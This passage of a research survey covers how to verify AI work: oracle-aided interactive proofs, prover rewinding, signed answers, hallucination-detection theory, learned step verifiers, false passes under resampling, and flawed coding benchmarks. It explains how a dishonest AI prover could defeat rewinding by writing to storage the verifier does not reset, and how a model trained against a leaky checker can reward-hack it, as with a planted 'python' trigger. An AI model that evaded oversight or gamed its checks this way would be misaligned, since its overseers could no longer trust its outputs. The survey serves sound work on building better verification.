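Votes are more promising, as long as they aren't close. If 6,000 of 10,000 judgments favour one option, reversing the majority takes more than 1,000 false answers, but if 5,010 do, it takes only eleven. The verifier doesn't know the true count in advance, but it can require a margin. If the record shows at least 5,501 favourable answers, and the checks make it unlikely that more than 500 are false, the verifier can be confident of a true majority. However, a verifier that requires this margin also rejects correct claims about close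 votes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps less with the contract. Suppose eleven experts answer each of the 10,000 questions. Reversing one unanimous verdict now takes six false answers out of 110,000. To catch at least one of them with 95% probability, the verifier has to check about 43,000 answers, over four times the number of judgments in the original review. Repeating each question protects against an occasional mistake, but the outcome can still depend on a few answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and which realistic tasks are robust.

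### Errors that the experts share

The theorems assume the oracle's answers are correct. Spot checks can therefore show that the prover misreported an expert, but not that the expert was wrong. Majority voting corrects random mistakes fairly well. If eleven experts each err 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if they all learned the same mistaken rule about indemnities, the majority will repeat the mistake however many experts vote.

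Robustness also gives some protection against errors the experts share, but those errors use up part of the margin. Suppose the correct answers would leave a margin of 5%, and the experts wrongly favour the prover's side on 3% of the questions. The prover then has to falsify only another 2%, and the verifier needs 149 checks instead of 59. If the experts' errors exceed 5%, they can change the result even if the prover is honest, and every check will pass.

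In a post about debate, researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, consider a similar assumption, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. They point out that this fraction depends on where the questions come from. Experts might misjudge only 1% of the clauses in ordinary contracts, all of them indemnities of one rare kind. If a model learns to write contracts full of such indemnities, the experts could be wrong on half of the questions they get. The error rate measured on ordinary contracts would then be a poor estimate of the error rate on the model's contracts.

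Measuring ε is also hard without correct answers to compare against, as a commenter on the post objected. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, if the kinds of questions are known in advance. This would catch mistakes caused by haste, but probably not mistakes that the larger team shares.

### Rewinding the prover

If the prover is an AI model, the verifier may be able to control the machine it runs on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this control to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model just after the model has worked out its record, asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so its answer to each one can't depend on them, and it can't do better than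 a prover that fixed the record in advance.

For robust tasks, this protocol needs about 1/ε oracle queries and no cryptography, and it works even against provers with unlimited computing power. After the verifier reads the task's description once, its remaining work hardly depends on the size of the task. The guarantee fails if the prover can write to storage that the verifier doesn't rewind, so a model with access to an outside server or a shared file could defeat the protocol.

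Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on robust computations with between 256 and 67 million oracle queries. Their oracle was a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With a false-acceptance probability of 2^−40, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries across all sizes. It was faster than running the computation directly only when the computation had at least about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The classifier answers almost instantly, so with a slow human oracle the saving in queries would be worthwhile at much smaller sizes. But these computations seem to have been far more robust than most real tasks. With ε = 5%, plain spot checks would need about 540 queries to reach the same false-acceptance probability, and 76 would be enough only if ε were around 30%.

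### Proofs that grow with the work

An assistant that works with someone for weeks keeps consulting people and databases, and starting a new proof after every step would be wasteful. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs short proofs that the prover can update after each step without keeping or repeating the earlier work. The verifier makes a number of oracle queries proportional to λ/ε, where λ is a security parameter. It also needs a secret key to keep the prover from knowing which answers it will check.

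The robustness condition here applies to every state the verifier certifies, including intermediate ones, so it is stricter than a condition on the final result alone. For example, the result of a final vote may stay the same despite hundreds of false answers, while the list of votes so far changes with each one. The proofs also get longer as the computation uses more memory.

Goldwasser and Kalai show that the secret key can't simply be dropped for robust tasks in general. Suppose a computation takes the majority of many answers, all of which are yes, and a verifier without a secret key or coin tosses checks an honest proof. It reads only a few answers, and anyone can work out which ones. If all the other answers are changed to no, the verifier still reads the same answers and accepts the same proof, although the majority is now no. The false claim meets the robustness condition because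 supporting it takes false answers to nearly half of the questions. The theorem covers deterministic verifiers that make few queries and whose public setup information is much shorter than the input, regardless of the proof's length.

### Signed answers

Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle digitally signs each question together with its answer, so that anyone with the public verification key can confirm that the pair is genuine. In Goldwasser and Kalai's construction, the prover gives a short proof that it carried out the task using correctly signed answers. Anyone can check this proof without holding a secret key or querying the oracle. This works even for parity, because a prover with limited computing power can't forge the one signature it would need to cheat.

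The signer has to be trustworthy and has to sign every answer that the task uses. This is practical for a database that signs its replies automatically. If the oracle is a human expert, the expert has to make all 10,000 judgments, and the prover can't substitute its own predictions. The signatures save the expert's time only later, when auditors or other users can check the result without asking the expert again. A signature doesn't make a judgment correct, so a shared misunderstanding about indemnities would still pass.

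Signatures also help when the data must stay private. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe a company that wants to convince a business partner that its secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the partner without revealing anything else about the molecule. They prove that no protocol can give such a proof for every oracle-aided computation, even if the verifier may work much longer than the computation itself. The result also holds for debate.

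A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random and pretend that it had passed every test. If test results are unpredictable, the partner can expose this only by asking the laboratory about that molecule. A partner who reliably rejects such bluffs must therefore also ask about the real molecule when the company is honest, and so learns its structure. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove that it holds valid signatures without showing them. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the partner has to trust it to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key secret.

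### The verifier needs a description of the task

In Chen and colleagues' model, the verifier has a description of the task but may be too weak to carry it out. For the contract, somebody must have written a procedure that specifies which questions to ask the experts and how to combine their answers. If the procedure doesn't include checking whether clauses contradict each other, the verifier can confirm that the prover followed it correctly and still accept a contradictory contract. They leave open whether similar protocols could work for tasks that people don't know how to do and for which they have no such description.

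## Theorems on errors that a verifier's information cannot reveal

A verifier cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one if everything it can examine is the same for both, however much time or computing power it has. It needs other information, and for some kinds of error, theorems now establish what information is enough.

### Learning what is false from examples of what is true

A large language model (LLM) hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn to detect this from true statements alone. In their model, a "language" is the set of all true statements in one possible world. The detector has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, and one of them, K, describes the real world. It receives the statements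 of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every statement in K eventually appears. It can also check whether the LLM would produce any given statement. After each example, it guesses whether everything the LLM can produce belongs to K. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

A chatbot says a product's warranty covers every day after purchase. The warranty may last any number of days, or for life, and the detector receives true statements of the form "day n is covered". Once the detector has received the statements for days 1 to 30, a 30-day warranty and a lifetime warranty fit equally well, but the chatbot is wrong if the warranty is the first and right if it is the second. More examples from a 30-day warranty will never rule out a lifetime one, because the lifetime warranty covers those days too.

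If these were the only two possibilities, the detector could still succeed by assuming 30 days until day 31 appeared. When every length is possible, no strategy works. An adversary can repeat day 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the warranty might last only one day. The adversary then repeats day 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, and continues this way through all the days. The examples eventually cover every day, so the warranty is for life and the chatbot was right, but the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely many times.

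Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists exactly when some algorithm can work out K from the same examples, a problem called language identification. Given such an algorithm, the detector only has to compare the LLM's statements with K. Conversely, a detector can be used to identify K by testing each candidate language as if it were an LLM's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains a false one, so the first remaining candidate is K.

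Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when identification is possible. Each language must have a finite set of telltale statements, and no candidate that is a strict subset of the language may contain them all. The lifetime warranty has no such set, because for any finite set of days, some shorter warranty covers them all.

It is less clear how often this condition fails in practice. Karbasi and colleagues say that detection is impossible for a collection in which language i contains all multiples of i. This seems mistaken, since the greatest common divisor of the examples settles on i after finitely many steps. Finite collections also always meet the condition. For example, if no warranty lasts more than 10,000 days, the detector can use the latest covered day seen so far as the limit. This limit will eventually be correct, but possibly not until day 10,000 appears among the examples, and there may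 be no sign of when it has become correct.

A single statement labelled false can show that a chatbot hallucinates. For example, the detector may receive the statement "day 31 is covered", labelled false, and find that the chatbot outputs it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable collection of candidate languages if the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label. The detector checks whether the LLM produces any statement labelled false, and classifies the LLM as reliable until it finds one. It doesn't use the list of candidate languages.

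This is weaker than it sounds, because the detector just goes through an answer key until it reaches one of the LLM's mistakes, and the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training on human feedback, but they leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Their model also leaves out prompts, and its detector gives one verdict on the whole LLM, so an LLM with a single false statement counts the same as one that is usually wrong.

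### Learning to check reasoning step by step

False examples also make a large difference to verifiers that check reasoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study verifiers that read a solution one step at a time and flag the first faulty step. A learner chooses from a family H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives random solutions, each marked as correct or with its first faulty step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the marks. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of solutions survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

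m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 1%, this is about 1,840 solutions.

The error rate applies only to solutions from the same source as the examples. If a model is told that the verifier rejected its fifth step, it will change that step and try again, and the verifier's training gives little evidence about whether the verifier will judge the new version correctly.

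Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution, wherever the solution came from. The same number of training problems is enough, but each problem must come with all its correct solutions, and the set of possible steps must be finite. The learner can then make its own negative examples, because any step that departs from every correct solution counts as faulty. If a problem has one correct solution of ten steps, and each step is chosen from 1,000 possible steps, the learner gets 9,990 negative examples. This approach may suit a solver that always follows the same procedure, but it suits ordinary mathematics badly because a valid proof that isn't on the list counts as faulty.

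When there are too many correct solutions to list, the learner may get only one random correct solution per problem and no faulty ones. To be sure of never accepting a faulty solution, it can accept only what all the remaining candidates accept. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs then grows with |H| instead of the logarithm of |H|, so a million candidates require about a million examples instead of 14. This can happen when each candidate rejects a different kind of correct solution, because each example then rules out only one candidate.

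Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, drop the assumption about where solutions come from. An adversary may choose each new solution in response to the verifier's earlier verdicts, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first faulty step. The total number of mistakes then depends on how many false passes the verifier may make over its lifetime. For a million candidates, their formula gives these limits:

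| False passes allowed | Mistakes of both kinds, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Some families force a verifier that must never pass a faulty solution to make 999,999 mistakes. In the family that Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing one false pass reduces the total to one mistake. A ban on false passes can therefore make a verifier reject so many correct solutions that it is almost useless while it is learning.

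Unlike an average error rate, these limits hold even when the generator adapts to the verifier. But they require a family of verifiers that includes a perfect one, and an expert who is always right. An organisation with such an expert can train a cheaper substitute.

### From judging validity to producing valid text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate the errors a model produces to how well it could serve as a verifier. Their theorem concerns base models, which have only learned to imitate a body of text. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The base model becomes a verifier if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, their result says that

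share of errors in the model's output ≥ false-pass rate + false-rejection rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in the training distribution.

This holds partly because each error that the verifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the total probability of these errors is at least the false-pass rate. The verifier also rejects valid statements that the model produces too rarely. If δ is small, the model must put the probability missing from these statements on other rejected statements, nearly all of which are errors.

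Birthdays are a good example because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If both error rates are 10% and δ is 1%, at least 18% of the model's answers are wrong. A model also can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A second model trained on the same text would verify these answers poorly because it would lack the same facts, but a verifier could check them against a civil register.

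The bound depends on δ being small, which is typical of base models but not of models trained further. A program that looks up answers in a database, and says it doesn't know when it finds none, need not make any errors. The bound also gives no assurance about a model that does well on the test, because random errors are usually easier to reject than a capable generator's errors.

### Checking a conclusion with less data than it took to reach

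Suppose a hospital buys a rule that predicts an illness from a blood test. It wants to check whether the rule is close to the best of its type, without collecting as much data as the company that made it. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls this PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification.

If some rule of this type is known to be perfect, the hospital can test the purchased rule on a modest random sample and count the errors. The sample needn't grow with the complexity of the rules, although more complex rules take more data to learn. Without a perfect rule, the task is harder, because the hospital may find that its rule errs on 15% of patients and still not know whether a better rule exists.

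The company can prove that no simple cutoff has an error rate below a certain level. Suppose 15% of patients are ill and have readings below 50, and another 15% are healthy and have readings above 60. A cutoff that classifies any of these ill patients correctly must lie below 50, so it calls all of these healthy patients ill. Any other cutoff misses all of these ill patients. Every cutoff therefore errs on at least 15% of patients, and the hospital only has to confirm the two percentages on a small sample of its own.

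Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of d separate cutoffs. The verifier needs about √d samples, while learning takes about d. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule with 10,000 cutoffs takes 100 samples to verify and 10,000 to learn. Their protocol allows an error rate of up to about twice the best possible, but learning to this looser standard still takes nearly d samples. The verifier needs fewer samples because it only tests whether the errors are distributed as the prover claims, which takes less data than estimating the distribution. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification in general is closely related to a test of this kind.

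In another of their protocols, the prover can look up the label of any case, while the verifier gets only random ones. The verifier needs the prover's answers to particular questions, and it chooses the questions so that it already knows some of the answers from its own data. The prover can't tell which ones the verifier knows, so it risks being caught whenever it lies.

Checking a rule doesn't always take less data than learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a family in which every rule calls exactly half of the possible kinds of patient healthy, and apply it to data in which everyone is ill. Every rule is therefore wrong about half of the kinds, and the best rule is wrong about the rarest half. To confirm that a rule is the best, the verifier has to find out which kinds are rare, and this takes about as much data as learning.

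A second prover doesn't always help either. *Refereed Learning* (2025) gives an example in which two provers disagree about which of two rules is right, and the verifier cannot decide until its random sample includes one particular case.

All these guarantees assume that the verifier's sample is correctly labelled and represents the cases that matter. If next year's patients differ from this year's, the hospital may have a valid proof about the wrong population. A rule that is close to the best of its type may also be too inaccurate to use. The protocols in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) can instead verify claims about how a model performs, even when its results are far from the best possible.

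### Mistakes that the written answer does not contain

A verifier can check every line of a solution and still approve a wrong answer if the solver misread the problem. For example, there are 16 ways to borrow at most two of five books. A solver who misreads "at most" as "at least" gets 26, even though every step of the calculation is valid.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of states. Each change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem to justify it, and language models judge whether the justification is good enough. They split the probability of missing an error into two parts:

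P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed).

The format is meant to expose more errors, because a hidden assumption should show up as an unexplained change. In a test with 95 flawed proofs, the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while a judge that assessed each proof as a whole caught 20. Both kinds of judge caught 19 of 20 arithmetic mistakes, which are visible in either format.

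Saldivar and Slivinski also state that if an error changes none of the states and leaves every justification valid, no verifier can detect it from the rewritten solution alone. This is almost true by definition, but it separates misreadings from faulty steps. A verifier can still catch the misread "at most" by comparing the first state with the question, and their system has a separate judge for this. They accept that the judge can miss subtle misreadings and words that gradually change meaning over several steps. The 95 proofs in the test contained hidden assumptions, invented citations, arithmetic mistakes, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems, so the test doesn't estimate how many misreadings the system misses. Formal proof checkers have a similar weakness, since a formal statement may not match the intended claim.

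Comparing an answer with the question doesn't help if the question leaves something out. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones and means landlines. A reply about mobile phones is wrong for this user, but neither the question nor the reply shows it. Their theorem leaves such cases out, while Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds a theory around them. With X for the input and Y for the output that the user wants, Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling

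R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the wanted output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is how much of it the input removes. A model works only from the input, so its output can't contain more information about Y than the input does, whatever the model's size. If four answers are equally common and the input narrows them to two equally likely ones, it removes one of the two bits of uncertainty, and the ceiling is 50%.

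The ceiling isn't a success rate, though. If one of the two remaining answers is right 90% of the time, a model that always picks it has a 90% success rate, although the ceiling is about 77%.

Majumdar divides the shortfall below 100% into a resolvable gap, which more context could close, and a subjective gap, which would remain whatever the context. Arithmetic has neither gap, medical diagnosis has a resolvable one because more tests can help, and creative writing has both. The gaps depend on which outputs count as equivalent. Many programs can meet the same specification, so even a fully specified coding task has a ceiling below 100% unless they all count as the same output. For an essay, the ceiling depends on which versions somebody decides are equally good.

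The ceiling restricts a verifier only if the verifier is missing the same context as the generator. A second language model that reads the question about phones has no more context than the first, but the user knows that the question was about landlines and can reject the reply immediately.

### What a fixed formal system can prove

Hasan (2026) claims a much broader limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as a single string x. Under the theorem, for large enough n, a formal theory that proves only true statements can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity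 above n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and then print x. The length of this program grows only with log n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement that x has complexity above n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out proving that a case is both compliant and more complex than some large n. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the claim about complexity can't be proved for large n. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is that a car must stay at least ten metres behind the one in front, one short program can certify every compliant case by reading the distance from the record and checking that it is at least ten metres, however random the rest of the record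 is.

Some policies defeat every fixed verifier, but this follows from the older result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. If a formal theory could prove "this program never stops" for exactly the programs that never stop, an algorithm could decide whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it never does.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case instead of relying on a universal verifier. This is often good advice, but the theorem does not support it, because Hasan's formal verifier already takes a separate proof for each case. The theorem also does not prevent such proofs from working where they exist. For example, a fixed proof checker can confirm a proof that a program with an obvious endless loop never stops.

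## Sampling until a test passes: the ceiling set by false passes

Few programs come with a proof that they work, so developers usually run tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output on a limited number of inputs. A language model can easily generate one program after another until one passes, which is called resampling. If only correct programs passed, resampling might let weak models match strong ones, since a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly solve it within a thousand. But some wrong programs also pass, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these false passes limit what resampling can achieve, however many attempts the model makes.

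### Why the number of attempts drops out

Take a single problem. Let p be the base rate, t the share of correct answers that pass the test, and f the false-pass rate. Each attempt produces a correct answer that passes with probability pt and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the answer fails and the generator tries again with the same probabilities as before. The first answer to pass is therefore correct with probability

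pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is Bayes' rule for one accepted answer, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Extra attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes. If s is the chance that a single attempt passes, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer within N attempts as the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.

Suppose two generators face the same test, which passes every correct answer (t = 1) and a tenth of the wrong ones (f = 0.1):

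| Base rate | Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct answer | Ends with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 10 | 69% | 28% |
| 20% | No limit | 71% | 29% |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10 | 27% | 52% |
| 5% | No limit | 34% | 66% |

A third generator that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt would beat the weakest one without using a test.

If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any generator that is sometimes right, and false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. When f isn't zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because wrong answers get more chances to pass first. If the test rejected half of the correct answers, the ceiling for the generator with a 20% base rate would fall from 71% to 56%. False rejections do the most harm when there is no second attempt. In data on software agents, Iyengar found that filtering a single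 attempt through an AI verifier reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

A small false-pass rate f matters little over a few attempts. Over N attempts, it lowers the success rate by at most N × f compared with a test that has no false passes, so ten attempts with f = 0.1% lose at most one percentage point.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same answer again from drawing a new one. Repeated checks help only if they are independent, and a fixed test suite gives the same result every time it runs on the same program.

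### Measurements on thin test suites

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with few tests each. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them against much larger test suites. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

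The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that failed the larger test suites. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

The share of passing solutions that are wrong depends on how often the model is right, as well as on the false-pass rate, which is the fraction of its wrong solutions that pass. Iyengar measured the false-pass rate for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Strong models make fewer errors, but thin tests miss a larger fraction of them. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, then at these rates 12% of the weak model's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. If the weak model's false-pass rate were also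 31%, 74% of its passing solutions would be wrong.

Verifiers that give a score, unlike pass/fail tests, can be partly adapted to a stronger generator by resetting the threshold for passing. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators at a fixed threshold. The number fell to 9 when the threshold was reset so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed.

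### When another attempt does more harm than good

The ceiling applies to one problem at a time. Over a mixture of problems, accepted answers get worse as the attempts go on, because the easy problems drop out first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with a base rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a base rate of 13%. The test passes all correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. If every earlier attempt has failed, the next one has these chances:

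| Attempt | A correct answer passes | A wrong answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% |

A problem that reaches a third attempt is almost certainly hard, and an answer that passes at that point is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the generator should stop after two attempts. If the harm is ten times the good, it should make no attempts.

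They found the same pattern in the real samples, with up to 200 attempts per problem. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The best number was often below ten, but when the penalty for errors was low, it was much higher for Code Llama, and they could not explain why. If wrong answers carry no penalty, there is no reason to stop, but few people who deploy software are in that position.

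### Correct answers reached by wrong mathematics

Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer. That check is nearly exact if the user wants the number, but it produces false passes if the user wants a valid derivation. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers and mark those with skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations or misunderstood concepts. One solution assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the right answer.

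Drawing more samples and picking the best with a scoring model raised accuracy, but the gap between correct answers and correct solutions remained. It was wider on harder problems, and wider for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters produced a smaller share of flawed solutions than a general one with 70 billion, mainly because the larger model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. GPT-4o was poor at finding these flaws. The study didn't include models trained to reason at length, which now dominate, so its rates are out of date.

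The most inflated measure was pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts matches the answer key. Guessing explains part of the inflation. Answers in the American AIME competition, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A generator that picked answers at random would have a 23% chance of matching the key at least once in 256 attempts.

### Training a generator on the test's verdicts

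Resampling leaves the generator unchanged, so f stays fixed, but training changes the generator and can raise f. Suppose the generator with a 20% base rate produces 100 answers, and 20 correct and 8 wrong ones pass the test above. If the model then learns to produce only answers like these 28, its first attempt will be right 71% of the time, up from 20%. But every error it still makes will pass the test, so f will have risen from 10% to 100%, and the test will no longer separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

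*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the ceiling formula to solutions that a model generates for its own training, and warns that heavy sampling lets in more of the rare wrong solutions that pass the test. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, with f = 0.1%, ten attempts have a 1% chance of adding at least one wrong solution to the training set, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance.

Training can also leave a model far below the ceiling if the model finds a kind of wrong answer that passes more reliably than a real attempt at the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers, in which a model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier rewards. It concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because nothing in the answer triggers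 them. In one experiment, reversing the reward on 40% of the questions lowered the final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, since solving the problem earned more reward.

The researchers planted that trigger on purpose, and ordinary tests may do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared small models trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, with others trained on about a hundred newer tests per problem. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems the two groups finished within 0.2 points of each other, and the data made a loss of more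 than 0.75 points unlikely. The rate of false passes stayed at about the same level from the first training steps. The models had made the same errors before training, so they hadn't learned new ways to pass the tests with wrong code.

This is good evidence that a leaky test isn't always disastrous, but it covers only 400 training steps, and the models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, may be too weak to find a good exploit. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded false passes in the main experiment and confirmed that 48% were really wrong. Larger test suites are sometimes wrong too, so studies that treat their results as correct, including those of Stroebl and colleagues and Iyengar, probably overstate the number of false passes.

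### Tests that are reliable only when they fail

Many tests check conditions that every correct answer must meet, so an answer that fails is certainly wrong, but one that passes may have an error the test doesn't look for. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that checking a claim at a finite set of points can refute it but can't certify it. In a trial with 20 mathematics problems, all three false passes occurred because the case that mattered wasn't among the points checked.

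In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call such tests one-sided and measure several of them on answers from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. TACO and CodeContests contain programming problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | Check | Failing answers that are wrong | Passing answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that fail |
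|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and constraints | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench | The model looks for errors | 96% | 46% | 13% |

The public tests catch about nine in ten wrong programs on both programming benchmarks, but a program that passes is much less likely to be correct on TACO, because only about 6% of the model's programs are correct there, compared with about 25% on CodeContests. On OlympiadBench, the model checks the answers and accepts 87% of the wrong ones, so a pass is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Even a check this weak can save an expert from reading some wrong answers, provided it rarely rejects correct ones.

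Standard training treats every pass as a success, so it rewards the hidden errors too. The method that Xu and colleagues propose only makes failing answers less likely. Lowering the probability of one answer doesn't determine which answers should replace it, so the model could drift towards new errors. To guard against this, the method eases off once a failing answer has become less likely than it was before training. It also scales each update by the share of the 16 sampled answers that passed, so passing answers still influence training without being directly rewarded. If none passed, it skips the problem.

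With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B produced at least one correct answer on 53% of problems after this training, averaged over five benchmarks, against 49% after standard training and 47% before any. The detailed results on CodeContests are more mixed:

| Training | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 51% |
| Standard | 37% | 49% |
| Failures only | 27% | 67% |

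Standard training made the model much better at its first attempt but narrowed the range of solutions it tried. Training on failures kept more variety, but the user then has to find the correct program among the 512. The public tests can't do this reliably, so a user who has only those tests may be better off with standard training. Training on failures also depends on the check catching a good share of errors. It did worse than standard training for the larger Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, where the check caught only 9% of wrong answers.

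### Software tests that accept bad patches and reject good ones

Changes to real software projects are harder to check than solutions to programming puzzles, because the tests cover only part of what a change can break. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system reads a bug report or feature request and writes a patch, which must pass the project's own tests.

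Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, but after inspecting a sample by hand, they estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong. In one case, a geometry library wrongly rejected coordinates as imaginary in a certain mode. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so the library then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

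A project needs more from a patch than correct behaviour. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have merged only about half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness, since they approved just 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback as a human contributor would. Newer models with a round of review could do much better.

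The tests also rejected correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

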